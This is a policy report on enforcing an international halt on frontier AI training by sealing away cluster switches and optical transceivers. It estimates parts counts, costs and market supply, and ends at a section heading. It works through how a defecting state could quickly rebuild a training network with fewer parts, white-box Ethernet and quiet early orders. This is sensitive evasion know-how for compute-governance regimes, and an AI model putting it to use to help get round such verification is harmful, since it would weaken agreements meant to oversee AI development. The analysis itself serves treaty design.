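# Replacing withheld optical transceivers and network switches from commercial supply

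## Training networks and the idea of storing their parts under seal

Companies train large AI models on training clusters, in which thousands of accelerators work together on one model over a fast network. Accelerators are chips for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The network consists mainly of switches, which forward data between the machines plugged into their ports, and optical transceivers, small plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light for a glass fibre and back. Without the network, a cluster's computers could only work separately, and none could train a leading model in a useful time.

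That dependence matters for any international agreement to stop or cap the training of the most advanced models (a "halt"). A halt needs something to hinder a state that changes its mind and wants to start a forbidden training run. One option is to remove the switches and transceivers from the clusters and store them under seal elsewhere, so that the accelerators stay in place but cannot work together. The obvious objection is that companies sell these parts worldwide, so a state could leave the sealed ones alone and buy others.

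### Why training needs a network

A large model is too big for one accelerator to hold or train. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes (GB), while the Nvidia H100 accelerators Meta used to train the model have 80 GB of memory each. Training must also keep running records for every parameter, and Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that the parameters and records together would fill the memory of at least 102 H100s. They also estimate that a developer would need far more, about 18,500 H100s, to finish the computation in 60 days, which is close to the "more than 16,000" that Meta reported.

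In most of Llama's training, a group of 128 accelerators held one complete copy of the model, and the cluster contained many such groups. In each training step, every group runs its own batch of text forward through its copy to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). It then runs the errors backward to compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Because each group's gradients reflect only its own text, the groups exchange and average them, then all apply the same average, which keeps the copies identical. Engineers call this exchange an all-reduce and the division of text among copies data parallelism.

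The exchange involves a lot of data because there is one gradient for every parameter. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, Scher and Thiergart (2024) calculate that each group training Llama sends and receives about 810 GB of gradients per step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the group needs about 131 GB per second in each direction to keep up. If the transfer took 60 seconds, every step would take about ten times as long, and so would the run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate 1.342 TB of gradients per step in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

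The accelerators within a group also exchange data with each other. Xu and colleagues list the usual ways to split a model among them. Tensor parallelism splits a single operation across several chips, which must constantly swap partial results, and any delay holds up all the work that follows. Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, so each chip only passes its results to the next. In models with many specialist sub-networks ("experts"), expert parallelism puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the ones it needs.

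### The path of the data

A cluster has two networks because it carries these two kinds of traffic. The scale-up network joins the accelerators inside a server or rack over short, very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. Xu and colleagues describe it as one tightly coupled system, with hundreds of gigabytes per second for each accelerator and low, predictable delay. The scale-out network joins the servers or racks into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand (a networking standard common in supercomputers). It connects thousands of machines or more, but the accelerators share its capacity and their data pass through several switches, so each accelerator gets less bandwidth and less predictable delays.

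The boundary between scale-up and scale-out networks is moving beyond the server. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) contrasts the traditional design, in which fast links stop at the edge of the server, with Huawei's CloudMatrix384, which joins 384 accelerators in one scale-up system. A halt that covered only scale-out equipment would leave such a system intact, with three times as many accelerators as each group that held a copy of Llama.

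Suppose an accelerator in one rack has gradients to send to an accelerator in another. A network card in its server copies the numbers from the accelerator's memory, splits them into addressed packets and sends them out of a port as electrical signals. Copper cable can carry signals at these data rates for only a few metres, so for longer distances a transceiver in the port uses a laser to send the data down a fibre as pulses of light. A transceiver in the switch at the other end converts the light back into electrical signals. The switch chip reads each packet's address and forwards it through the right port, where another transceiver converts the signals back into light. No single switch in a large cluster has enough ports for every machine, so a packet typically goes up from a switch near the sender to a higher-level switch, then down to a switch near the receiver. The receiving network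 card writes the numbers into its accelerator's memory. The accelerators add the gradients, and the averages travel by similar routes.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's own Ethernet network for AI clusters, recommends networks with few layers of switches and many ports on each switch, for reasons of performance, fault tolerance, power, cost and cabling. Nvidia has an interest in selling such switches, but the link between port count and number of layers is hard to dispute. A substitute switch with fewer ports is worse even if each port is just as fast, because the builder needs more layers of switches and therefore more transceivers.

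Removing either the transceivers or the switches breaks the path, but there is good reason to seal both during a halt. If only the transceivers were removed, short copper cables could still connect the servers in a rack to their nearest switch. If only the switches were removed, a state might run fibre directly between network cards in a ring or a grid, which would be awkward for a cluster of thousands but perhaps still possible.

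### Proposals to limit the network

Several researchers have proposed governing AI through these networks. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, introduced the "fixed set" in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a paper about technical features that might exempt chips from US export controls. A fixed set is a small number of chips with fast links to one another and no easy way to link to others. The owner can use each set for modest work but cannot gather thousands of chips into one training run. In the original version, controls on the chip enforce this limit. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that network hardware could also enforce it, by giving a pod of a few dozen GPUs a single slow connection to the rest of the world.

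Scher and Thiergart quantify a version of the idea that suits chips already in use, because it changes only the equipment around them. It relies on inference (running a finished model for its users) needing far less communication than training. Copies of a model that serve users don't need to exchange data with each other. Each copy only receives and sends text, which is tiny compared with gradients. At 17 bits per token, a pod of 128 accelerators running Llama would take in about 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, some 1.5 million times less than the 131 GB per second that ordinary training needs.

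Not all of that gap is usable, since developers know how to train with much less communication. A pod can take a hundred steps alone before it reconciles its copy of the model with the others, and it can compress what it sends about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart allow for both savings in full, a 10,000-fold reduction that lowers the required bandwidth to about 13 megabytes (MB) per second. They want even this kind of training to run about a hundred times slower than it otherwise would, so they propose pods of 128 accelerators with fast links inside and a limit of 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second, or Mb/s) in each direction between a pod and everything outside it. At that speed, one ordinary exchange of Llama's gradients would take about 75 days.

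Scher and Thiergart call the figure illustrative. The cap is only about one and a half times the 85 KB per second they assign to inference, and hardware has improved since. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-accelerator unit serving DeepSeek-R1 could need around 1.4 MB per second, more than ten times the cap. They suggest 1 to 10 Mb/s as a starting point for negotiation, and they have built a small prototype that distinguishes inference traffic from training traffic. The exact cap will change, probably upward, but ordinary training still needs several orders of magnitude more bandwidth than inference.

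A pod behind a 1 Mb/s connection would also need 75 days just to load the model into memory. Scher and Thiergart therefore want networking equipment with a control that has two settings, 1 Mb/s for daily work and about 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for occasional large transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and security cameras would check the setting. Supervisors would watch the supply of cables and other parts for tampering, and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) might surround each pod in case someone hid a wireless link inside. The inspectors would never need to see the code, data or model, which is a large part of the appeal for states that guard all three.

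The weakness is that the fast equipment stays in the building. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that after a change in a country's priorities, "it would be very easy to break such a treaty agreement", and they give the US withdrawal from the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme as an example of such a change. They think limits that had to last for decades would need to be more permanent than networking equipment, but add that many other mechanisms would also fail against years of open defiance. Harack and colleagues likewise say that an owner could easily reconfigure such a set-up, and they conclude that it needs comprehensive monitoring.

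Monitoring with a camera, by contrast, can show other governments that somebody has turned the control, but it does not slow that person down. Network taps have the same limit. They intercept the data passing between chips so that verifiers can compare it with the uses the owner has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines them at length. A tap could produce better evidence of a breach than a bandwidth meter, but a state that no longer cares about being caught could train on its cluster as readily as before.

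### Taking the equipment away

Under a stronger arrangement, technicians would remove the fast transceivers and switches and record each item's serial number while inspectors from the other parties watched. The parts would be stored in containers with tamper-evident seals, at a site well away from any accelerators and under cameras or a joint guard. The owner could keep the accelerators and servers and continue running finished models on them. This idea, called separation, combines the pod proposals with the old practice of storing nuclear warheads apart from missiles.

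Separating the parts has some practical advantages. They are small compared with the halls they came from, and technicians already swap them as routine maintenance. A transceiver contains no model weights or training data, so a state reveals little by handing it over. If the halt ends by agreement, the owner gets the parts back.

Storing network parts under seal cannot remove every connection from a cluster, because an inference pod still has to receive requests and load models. Scher and Thiergart note that ordinary Ethernet cable typically carries at least 1 Gb/s. At that speed, Llama's 810 GB would load in under two hours, but the link would be a thousand times faster than their cap for a pod. The rules would have to specify which basic networking equipment may stay, and someone would still have to monitor how the owner used it.

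The nuclear precedent is useful mostly as a contrast, because warheads are harder to replace than network switches. Outside analysts long believed that China, India and Pakistan kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. To use such a weapon, a government must take the warhead out of its bunker, move it and mount it, and those hours or days give other governments time to notice and its own leaders time to reconsider. The government can't avoid this delay by buying or quickly making another warhead. Warheads need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes large plants and usually years to produce, nobody openly sells finished ones, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers that signed it to hand them over. Network switches are catalogue products that cloud companies and telephone carriers buy in bulk, so a stored switch may well have a commercial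 substitute.

A state that wants its cluster back can therefore retrieve the sealed parts or obtain working substitutes, by buying or making them. The retrieval time is how long the first option takes, and the replacement time is how long the second takes. If the state has permission to retrieve the parts, say under a withdrawal clause, it may have to wait out a notice period. If it takes them by force, it has to get past the guards, truck the parts home and reinstall them, which might take days if the store is on its own territory and might be impossible without a war if the store is abroad.

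Negotiators have much more control over how long it takes to retrieve sealed parts than over how long it takes to replace them. They choose the storage site, the guards and the notice period, but replacement time depends on factories, order books and warehouse stocks that the seals don't cover. Unless the halt also covers trade in these parts, a state can start replacing them early. A broken seal would alert the other parties, but an order for switches looks like any other order, and a state could place one months before it announced anything.

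A state could recover its network by seizing the stored parts or by replacing them, and the quicker route sets the delay. If replacement takes years, it is worth arguing about where to put the store and who should guard it. If it takes a few weeks, a state can leave every seal intact, and even the most secure vault delays it by only those weeks. The value of separation therefore depends on how long a state would need, starting from an ordinary commercial market, to replace the switches and transceivers of a cluster large enough to matter.

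## How many switches and transceivers a training cluster needs

A state that leaves the seals intact has to order new parts, and how many it needs depends on the layout of its network. Most training clusters use a fat-tree, or Clos, network. Anyone who knows the number of accelerators and the number of ports on each switch can estimate the parts list for such a network with simple arithmetic.

### The fat-tree and its arithmetic

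A fat-tree is a network of switches arranged in tiers. Accelerators plug into the bottom tier, the leaf switches. Each leaf uses half its ports for accelerators and the other half for cables to the tier above, so all its accelerators can send data to other parts of the cluster at full speed at the same time. Engineers call this full bisection bandwidth, or full bandwidth for short.

Suppose every switch has k ports. In a two-tier network, each leaf switch serves k/2 accelerators and runs one cable to each of k/2 top switches, or spines. Each spine can reach k leaves, so the largest two-tier network has k leaves and k²/2 accelerators. Each accelerator accounts for two cables and three switch ports (one on the leaf facing down, one on the leaf facing up and one on a spine), so a cluster of N accelerators needs 3N/k switches and 2N cables.

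Larger clusters need a third tier. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) sets out the standard construction, which has k pods. Each pod contains k/2 leaf switches and k/2 middle switches, and (k/2)² core switches connect the pods. Each leaf still serves k/2 accelerators, so the maximum is k³/4 accelerators. Each accelerator requires five switch ports and three cables, so a cluster of N accelerators needs 5N/k switches and 3N cables.

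Each additional tier adds two switch ports and one cable per accelerator. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) finds that a network for 800,000 GPUs built with 64-port switches needs four tiers and 87,500 switches. This matches the pattern, since four tiers use seven switch ports per GPU and 7 × 800,000 / 64 = 87,500.

These formulas cover only the scale-out network and assume one port per accelerator. Faster scale-up links do not shrink that network. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack connects its GPUs over copper NVLink cables, but every GPU keeps its own port to the scale-out network, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm therefore rejected some investors' conclusion that the rack would reduce the number of transceivers clusters need. Some scale-up networks add to the transceiver count, such as that of Huawei's CloudMatrix384,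 which runs over fibre.

### Two worked cases

Two tiers of switches with 128 ports of 400G are just enough to connect 8,192 accelerators with one 400G port each, because 128²/2 is 8,192. The cluster needs 128 leaf switches and 64 spine switches, or 192 in total, and 16,384 cables. If every cable is optical, 32,768 cable ends need a transceiver.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators built with the same switches needs three tiers, which could serve up to 524,288 accelerators. The formula gives about 3,900 switches, 300,000 cables and 600,000 transceiver ends. If short copper cables connect the accelerators to their leaf switches, 100,000 of the cables need no transceivers, and the number of transceiver ends falls to 400,000.

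A cluster twelve times larger needs about twenty times as many switches because its network has an extra tier. Seals on network parts are worth more per accelerator in a very large cluster than in a small one.

A buyer would also need spares. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* describes dust from construction sites getting into optical connectors. Nvidia's engineers found that a "non-negligible portion" of the cables in new clusters malfunction, and they switch off the bad links to protect the rest of the network.

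### Faster ports

A switch chip has a fixed total capacity, so it can serve fewer ports when each port is faster. A chip that handles 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) can serve 128 ports at 400G but only 64 at 800G. With half as many ports per switch, a cluster needs twice as many switches in each tier, and three tiers can connect only 65,536 accelerators. That is too few for the 100,000-GPU cluster at 800G that Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) plan in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. A fourth tier would connect all the GPUs, but the cluster would then need about 10,900 switches and 800,000 transceiver ends.

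Newer switches have enough ports to offset the increase in port speed. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes an InfiniBand switch with 144 ports of 800G. Three tiers of that switch can connect 100,000 accelerators at 800G, which reduces the count to about 3,500 switches and 600,000 ends. If each accelerator had 1.6T, it would use two of those ports, and every figure would double. A state could instead rebuild an 800G cluster at 400G, which would halve the switching capacity it had to obtain but slow training somewhat.

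A cluster can need fewer physical modules than it has ends. Nvidia sells a 1.6T module that holds two separate 800G links, so a switch with 72 sockets has 144 ports. The server's network card takes a single 800G module. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators therefore needs 100,000 single modules in the servers and 250,000 double modules in the switches, or 350,000 modules for 600,000 ends.

Nvidia also offers this switch platform with the optics built in next to the switch chip. With this version, inspectors would have no module to unplug at the switch's end and would have to take the whole switch. A state could replace it with the version that has sockets, but would also need the modules.

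### Real clusters against the formulas

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster with a three-tier network. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each rack holds 16 GPUs and one switch, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 GPUs with full bandwidth, and eight pods make up the cluster. Meta departed from the textbook layout by providing only a seventh of full bandwidth between pods and, according to its engineering article (Meta, 2024), by connecting the GPUs to the rack switch with copper.

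A full-bandwidth, all-optical fat-tree for 24,576 GPUs would need about 147,000 transceiver ends, or 6 per GPU. Meta's design needs about 56,000, or 2.3 per GPU. Its first hop needs no transceivers, its second hop uses 24,576 cables at 400G, and its top hop, which has reduced bandwidth, uses about 3,500 more. Each of these cables needs a transceiver end on both sides.

The switch formula, by contrast, gives too low a number. With 128-port switches it gives 960 for the whole cluster, but Meta has 1,536 rack switches alone, one for each rack. Each serves 16 GPUs, while a fully used 128-port leaf switch would serve 64. Above the racks, Meta uses modular switches, large chassis that hold many cards of ports, so the number of switches there depends on the chassis size the buyer chooses. A state replacing Meta's network would have more freedom than the switch count suggests, because many of the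 switches could be small.

DeepSeek's figures fit the formulas much better. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares several layouts built from 64-port 400G switches. Its cost estimates follow a method published with Slim Fly, a rival network layout.

| Layout | Accelerators | Switches | Switch-to-switch cables | Estimated cost | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | 2,048 | 96 | 2,048 | $9 million | $4,390 |
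| Eight separate two-tier networks | 16,384 | 768 | 16,384 | $72 million | $4,390 |
| Three tiers | 65,536 | 5,120 | 131,072 | $491 million | $7,500 |

Each switch count equals 3N/k or 5N/k. The cable counts are N lower than the formulas give because DeepSeek left out the cable from each accelerator to its leaf switch. The company designed its own network for 16,384 GPUs but installed just over 2,000 because of what the paper calls "policy and regulatory constraints".

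The largest clusters of 2026 are harder to check because their owners publish layouts but not parts lists. Araujo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Microsoft and three chip companies, report a training job on 75,000 GPUs. Their large Nvidia clusters give each GPU 800 Gb/s through two tiers of switches. At full bandwidth, 75,000 GPUs would need about 3,500 switches of 51.2 Tb/s and 300,000 transceiver ends at 800G. The paper gives no totals except that each supercomputer has "many thousands of switches", which is consistent with the switch estimate.

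A cluster of 100,000 accelerators may not fit in one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta network with three tiers inside each building and further links between buildings. The worked figure for this size leaves out those links, so it may be low for a cluster that spans several buildings.

### Designs that need fewer parts

A state in a hurry could choose whichever network layout needed the fewest parts rather than rebuild the one it had. Network engineers have already worked out several ways to use fewer switches and transceivers.

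The most effective option is to build several separate networks, or planes. Each network card splits its 800 Gb/s into eight 100 Gb/s streams and sends each through a different plane. A 51.2 Tb/s switch chip can provide 64 ports at 800 Gb/s or 512 at 100 Gb/s, and with k = 512 a two-tier network reaches 131,072 accelerators. Araujo and colleagues calculate that this design needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network at full bandwidth. The formulas give the same ratios, with 2N cables instead of 3N and 3N/k switches instead of 5N/k.

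The network cards must spread each transfer over the planes and reassemble it at the other end. Cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom can now do this, and the group has published its method under an open licence. The separation that the halt's drafters might require would probably leave the cards in the servers, in which case a state with recent servers would already have this capability.

Older servers can get most of the benefit without such cards. DeepSeek gave each of the eight GPUs in a server its own card and connected the first GPU of every server to one plane, the second to another, and so on. When a GPU has data for a GPU on a different plane, the data first move within the server to the card on that plane. DeepSeek tested this layout against a conventional one on 2,048 GPUs, and both processed about 273 billion tokens a day. Gherghescu and colleagues apply the same idea to whole racks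 and combine it with four planes, which cuts their 800,000-GPU network from 87,500 switching chips to 39,000 and from 2.4 million switch-to-switch cables to about 800,000.

A cluster also needs fewer switches and transceivers if the upper tiers of its network have less bandwidth, as Meta's did. Accelerators that exchange the most data can sit in the same pod, so the links between pods carry less. For this reason, Gherghescu and colleagues argue that full bandwidth across an entire training cluster does not make sense. Reducing bandwidth slows some jobs, but a state short of parts may accept that.

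Using copper cables within racks reduces the number of transceivers a cluster needs, but not the number of switches. Copper is also hard to use in a network split into planes, because a leaf switch that serves 256 GPUs must connect to racks beyond copper's reach. OpenAI's clusters, for instance, use optical modules at the network cards.

These choices give the following counts for 100,000 accelerators at 400G with 128-port switches. The last row assumes a top tier with a seventh of full bandwidth, the ratio Meta uses.

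| Design | Switches | Optical cables | Transceiver ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, all optical | 3,900 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Three tiers, copper in the racks | 3,900 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Two tiers in four planes, all optical | 2,300 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Three tiers, copper in the racks, thin top tier | 2,600 | 114,000 | 229,000 |

A cluster of this size needs about 230,000 to 600,000 transceiver ends and about 2,300 to 3,900 switches. The low end is the better guide to what a determined state would order, so a negotiator who estimated the delay from the textbook network would overstate it.

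Some layouts need no switches, such as a torus, in which each machine connects directly to its neighbours in a grid. *RailX* (2025), a paper proposing a cheaper network, notes that a torus suits the exchange of gradients and avoids the expense of switches. But a torus has limited bandwidth between distant parts of the cluster, which hurts performance at large scale.

### Prices and the network's share of the cost

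Transceiver prices have fallen considerably, though estimates are rough. Gherghescu and colleagues used a price of about $1,000 for a 400G module in 2024. RCR Wireless' *Inside the coherent pluggable flywheel* (2026) cites the market research firm Cignal AI, which found that suppliers shipped 10 million modules of 400G and faster for over $5 billion in a single quarter, apparently the last of 2025. That averages about $500 each, across both cheap 400G modules and more expensive 1.6T ones.

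The price decline may be slowing. Cignal AI (2026) found in the first quarter of 2026 that component shortages were holding back the usual price cuts. 赵's *中际旭创电话会* reports on an investor call that Innolight, a leading Chinese transceiver maker, held after a rumour that rivals were offering 1.6T modules at $600. Innolight's managers denied the rumour and said their prices for the following year would be far higher. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they also noted that a single price means little when modules differ in laser type and reach.

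Switch prices are harder to estimate because large buyers negotiate them privately, but DeepSeek's table gives a rough upper limit. The two-tier network costs $4,390 per accelerator for three switch ports and two cables. Adding a third tier requires two more ports and one more cable per accelerator, and costs about $3,100 more. If unit prices are the same in both layouts, the difference between these two amounts, about $1,300, is the price of one switch port and the cable to the accelerator. Even if that cable were free, a 64-port switch at 400G would cost at most about $80,000. A 128-port switch might then cost up to $160,000, and probably less, since newer chips tend to be cheaper per port.

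At DeepSeek's rates, a network for 8,192 accelerators would cost about $36 million. A network for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $750 million with three tiers, or $440 million with two tiers and several planes. Transceivers at $500 each would make up $300 million of the three-tier cost.

Gherghescu and colleagues put a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs at $3 million in 2024, so 100,000 GPUs would cost about $4.2 billion. On these figures, a three-tier network at 400G is about 15 percent of the combined cost of GPUs and network. Gherghescu and colleagues say networking is commonly budgeted at 10 percent of a data centre's cost, while The Next Platform, a trade publication, put InfiniBand at 20 percent of the cost of an AI cluster in an article on a 2023 Meta event. *RailX* estimates that a three-tier network at 800G adds 21.9 percent. The estimates differ partly because some include the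 building and its power supply and others include only the computers.

A state whose transceivers and switches are under seal has already paid for its accelerators, so the only remaining expense for a working cluster is a replacement network. Even if scarcity tripled every price, the network for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $2.3 billion, roughly half of what the racks originally cost.

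## Buying replacement switches

Most data centres run on Ethernet switches, whether or not they do AI work. A state can buy from many sellers if these switches are good enough for training, but from only a few, perhaps just one, if training needs InfiniBand or a special kind of Ethernet.

### What is inside an ordinary switch

A data-centre switch is a flat metal box with a row of sockets on the front for transceivers or copper cables. It contains one large switch chip, a small processor with memory, power supplies and fans. Many brands buy the switch chip from a merchant supplier, which sells chips to any switch maker. Broadcom is the largest merchant supplier, and Marvell is a smaller one. Cisco and Nvidia design their own chips and use them mostly in their own switches.

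Many more companies make the boxes. Arista, Cisco and HPE sell finished products with their own software, while contract manufacturers such as Celestica also sell plain "white boxes" directly to cloud companies. *Worldwide Ethernet Switch Market Grew 35.2% in the Third Quarter of 2025* (Butler and Jirovsky, 2025), from the market research firm IDC, puts such direct sales at 30.2 percent of data-centre switch revenue that quarter.

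The buyer of a white-box switch chooses its operating system separately. SONiC, which Microsoft started, is open source, and several firms sell alternatives. Large cloud companies can turn a switch into a router by loading different software (Prickett Morgan, 2026, *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*). Open software is also useful to a state under embargo because nobody can withdraw a copy of SONiC that the state already has, although a vendor can refuse it support, updates and licences.

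The switch chips in many of the largest clusters handle 51.2 Tb/s, and a generation with twice that capacity arrived in 2026. Broadcom (2026) announced in March that it was shipping its 102.4 Tb/s Tomahawk 6 in production volume, less than nine months after the first samples. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) reports that Cisco had announced a chip of the same capacity in February, and Marvell (2026) introduced one in June for customers to sample. A 102.4 Tb/s chip can serve 256 ports at 400G. A state that obtained such chips could build its three-tier network for 100,000 accelerators with about 2,000 switches instead of 3,900.

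Switch chips come from far fewer suppliers than the switches themselves. Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco and Nvidia are all American, so a US export ban on switch chips would affect switches from dozens of brands, including many assembled in Asia. The ban would not stop the United States from resuming training, but China would have to rely on its own chip designers, stockpiles or smuggling.

### The size of the market

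Buyers spent $32.5 billion on data-centre Ethernet switches in 2025, 53.5 percent more than the year before, according to IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026). They spent another $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026. IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026) attributes 34.1 percent of that quarter's revenue to 200G and 400G switches and 35.8 percent to 800G switches. Buyers therefore spent about $7 billion in three months on switches fast enough for a modern training cluster.

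A state's order would be small by comparison. At $160,000 per switch, the upper limit from DeepSeek's figures, 3,900 switches would cost about $620 million, or 9 percent of the quarter's spending on fast switches. The 2,300 switches in the two-tier design would come to about 5 percent.

Revenue growth overstates the growth in physical supply. Prickett Morgan suspects that a good part of the increase comes from higher component prices, especially for memory. The market research firm Dell'Oro Group, whose figures appear in Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*, expects supply to limit sales for at least one to two more years, so a state would compete with other buyers for its 5 or 9 percent.

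Office and campus switches would not help, since many of their ports run at 10 Gb/s or less. They are also in short supply. IT-Online's *Higher campus switch prices drive record revenue* (2026) cites Dell'Oro's finding that the average price of campus switches rose 18 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and that some vendors could not fill all their orders.

### What training demands of the network

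Training needs remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads data directly from one machine's memory and a second card writes it directly into another's, including accelerator memory. In ordinary networking, each server's processor and operating system handle every transfer and copy the data. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this slower path can hold up training (*The Life of a Token*, 2026).

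Network cards perform RDMA and switches only forward the packets, so removing the switches does not remove a cluster's RDMA capability. InfiniBand supports RDMA natively. Ethernet clusters usually use RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE), whose second version wraps each message in standard internet packets that ordinary switches can forward. Owners can set many of Nvidia's network cards to run either InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a state whose InfiniBand switches were under seal could often connect the same cards to Ethernet switches.

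Training also needs a network that rarely loses packets. When many accelerators send data to the same port at once, the switch's buffer fills, and an ordinary Ethernet switch drops whatever does not fit. Traditional RoCE cards recover slowly because they resend the lost packet and everything after it. InfiniBand avoids these drops with credits, which let a sender transmit only when the next device has reported free buffer space. Ethernet switches can get a similar result with priority flow control, in which a switch with a nearly full buffer signals the device sending to it to pause. Pauses can spread backwards through the network, so engineers usually add congestion control, which slows the original senders before the buffers fill.

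Good congestion control may matter less than buyers expect. *Impact of RoCE Congestion Control Policies on Distributed Training of DNNs* (2022), a study from the University of Texas at Austin and Georgia Tech, compared several schemes with plain priority flow control and found little effect on overall training performance. The study predates clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, but it suggests that a state could start with priority flow control, which most data-centre switches already have.

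Balancing the traffic is probably harder. An ordinary switch chooses a path for each flow of data by running the packet's addresses through a formula. This works well when thousands of small flows share the network, because the load evens out across the links. But training produces a few very large flows that start at once. If the formula puts two of them on one link, each gets half the speed while another link may be idle, and the whole cluster waits for the slowest transfer.

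Engineers can reduce congestion in the switches or in the servers. Broadcom (2025) advertises a load-balancing feature in its standard chips that steers traffic away from congested links further along the path. Araujo and colleagues' method balances the load in the network cards, so the switches have much less to do. Ultra Ethernet, a newer open standard for AI and scientific computing, adds explicit congestion management.

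IBM has shown that a company can add these functions to an existing network. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes how its engineers enabled RoCE in 2023 on Vela, a training cluster inside the company's ordinary cloud. They had to install new drivers on the servers and build a system to manage congestion, because a cloud network that tolerates lost packets does not suit RDMA.

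### Ethernet against InfiniBand

Meta has come close to running a controlled comparison of InfiniBand and Ethernet. In 2024 it described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, one for each type of network, and it trained Llama 3.1 405B on Ethernet. The Ethernet cluster used Arista switches and switches of Meta's own open design, with merchant chips inside.

Meta still had to adapt the network. According to its paper on the Llama 3 models, it split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 flows, changed the path formula so that the flows spread out better, and used switches with unusually large buffers in the top tier. With these changes it ran the cluster without the usual congestion control. During 54 days of training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 35 of them to switches or cables and 148 to faulty GPUs.

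A state would have to plan for the time that tuning takes. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that their large clusters performed worse and less consistently than small ones until they changed the job scheduler, the routing and the communication software. A state with experienced engineers could do some of this tuning on a small test network before it broke the agreement, but problems that appear only at full scale would have to wait.

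InfiniBand has lower latency, the delay before a message arrives, than RoCE. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers measured the latency of 64-byte messages. Between machines on the same leaf switch, it was 2.8 microseconds over InfiniBand and 3.6 over RoCE. Between machines on different leaf switches, it was 3.7 and 5.6. They concluded that RoCE did not yet fully meet the needs of large AI systems and asked vendors for Ethernet switches without the features that RDMA does not use.

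These differences are small for training, in which accelerators send large blocks of data. Even if a training step included 10,000 exchanges between leaf switches, one after another, an extra 1.9 microseconds each would add only 19 milliseconds. Llama's steps took 6.2 seconds, so the run would take about 0.3 percent longer. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because their accelerators exchange many smaller messages, but the gap is narrowing. Techzine's *Broadcom launches Tomahawk Ultra with 250ns network latency* describes a merchant chip with a delay of 0.25 microseconds, no lost packets and packet headers of 10 bytes instead of 46, which is much of what DeepSeek's engineers requested.

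InfiniBand's more important advantage is a feature called SHARP, which lets its switches add up the gradients as they pass through and send back only the total. An accelerator then sends each gradient about once, while common methods without SHARP make it send nearly twice as much data. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a paper on training across several data centres, treats InfiniBand with SHARP as the performance ceiling for this kind of exchange, called an all-reduce. A state that moved to ordinary Ethernet would lose SHARP, and each all-reduce might take up to twice as long.

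Vendors of AI-specific Ethernet also claim that it performs much better than standard Ethernet. In 2024 Nvidia said that its Spectrum-X network at xAI's Colossus cluster, which then had 100,000 GPUs, sustained 95 percent of its theoretical data throughput, and that standard Ethernet would reach only 60 percent. Cisco claims that its new chip shortens jobs by 28 percent. Both companies are selling the better option, so these figures probably show standard Ethernet at its worst. If Nvidia's figures are right and communication takes a fifth of each training step, moving from 95 to 60 percent would make each step about 12 percent longer. That delay would matter little to a state that had already decided to break an agreement.

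Buyers seem to find Ethernet good enough for AI clusters. In mid-2023, it had less than 20 percent of the market for networks between accelerators, according to Dell'Oro figures in Lightwave's *Ethernet maintains a lead over InfiniBand in the AI race*. Dell'Oro Group (2026) found that it accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in 2025, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI were among the companies adopting it. Communications Today (2026) reports that Ethernet's share was still about two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, but that InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same period, so some customers evidently still prefer InfiniBand when they can get it.

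Part of the Ethernet total is Nvidia's Spectrum-X, but the largest seller of Ethernet switches for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026 was Celestica, the contract manufacturer, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. A state that ordered white-box switches would be buying what many AI companies already use. The 75,000-GPU training job that Araujo and colleagues report also ran over Ethernet.

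### Scale-up switches are harder to replace

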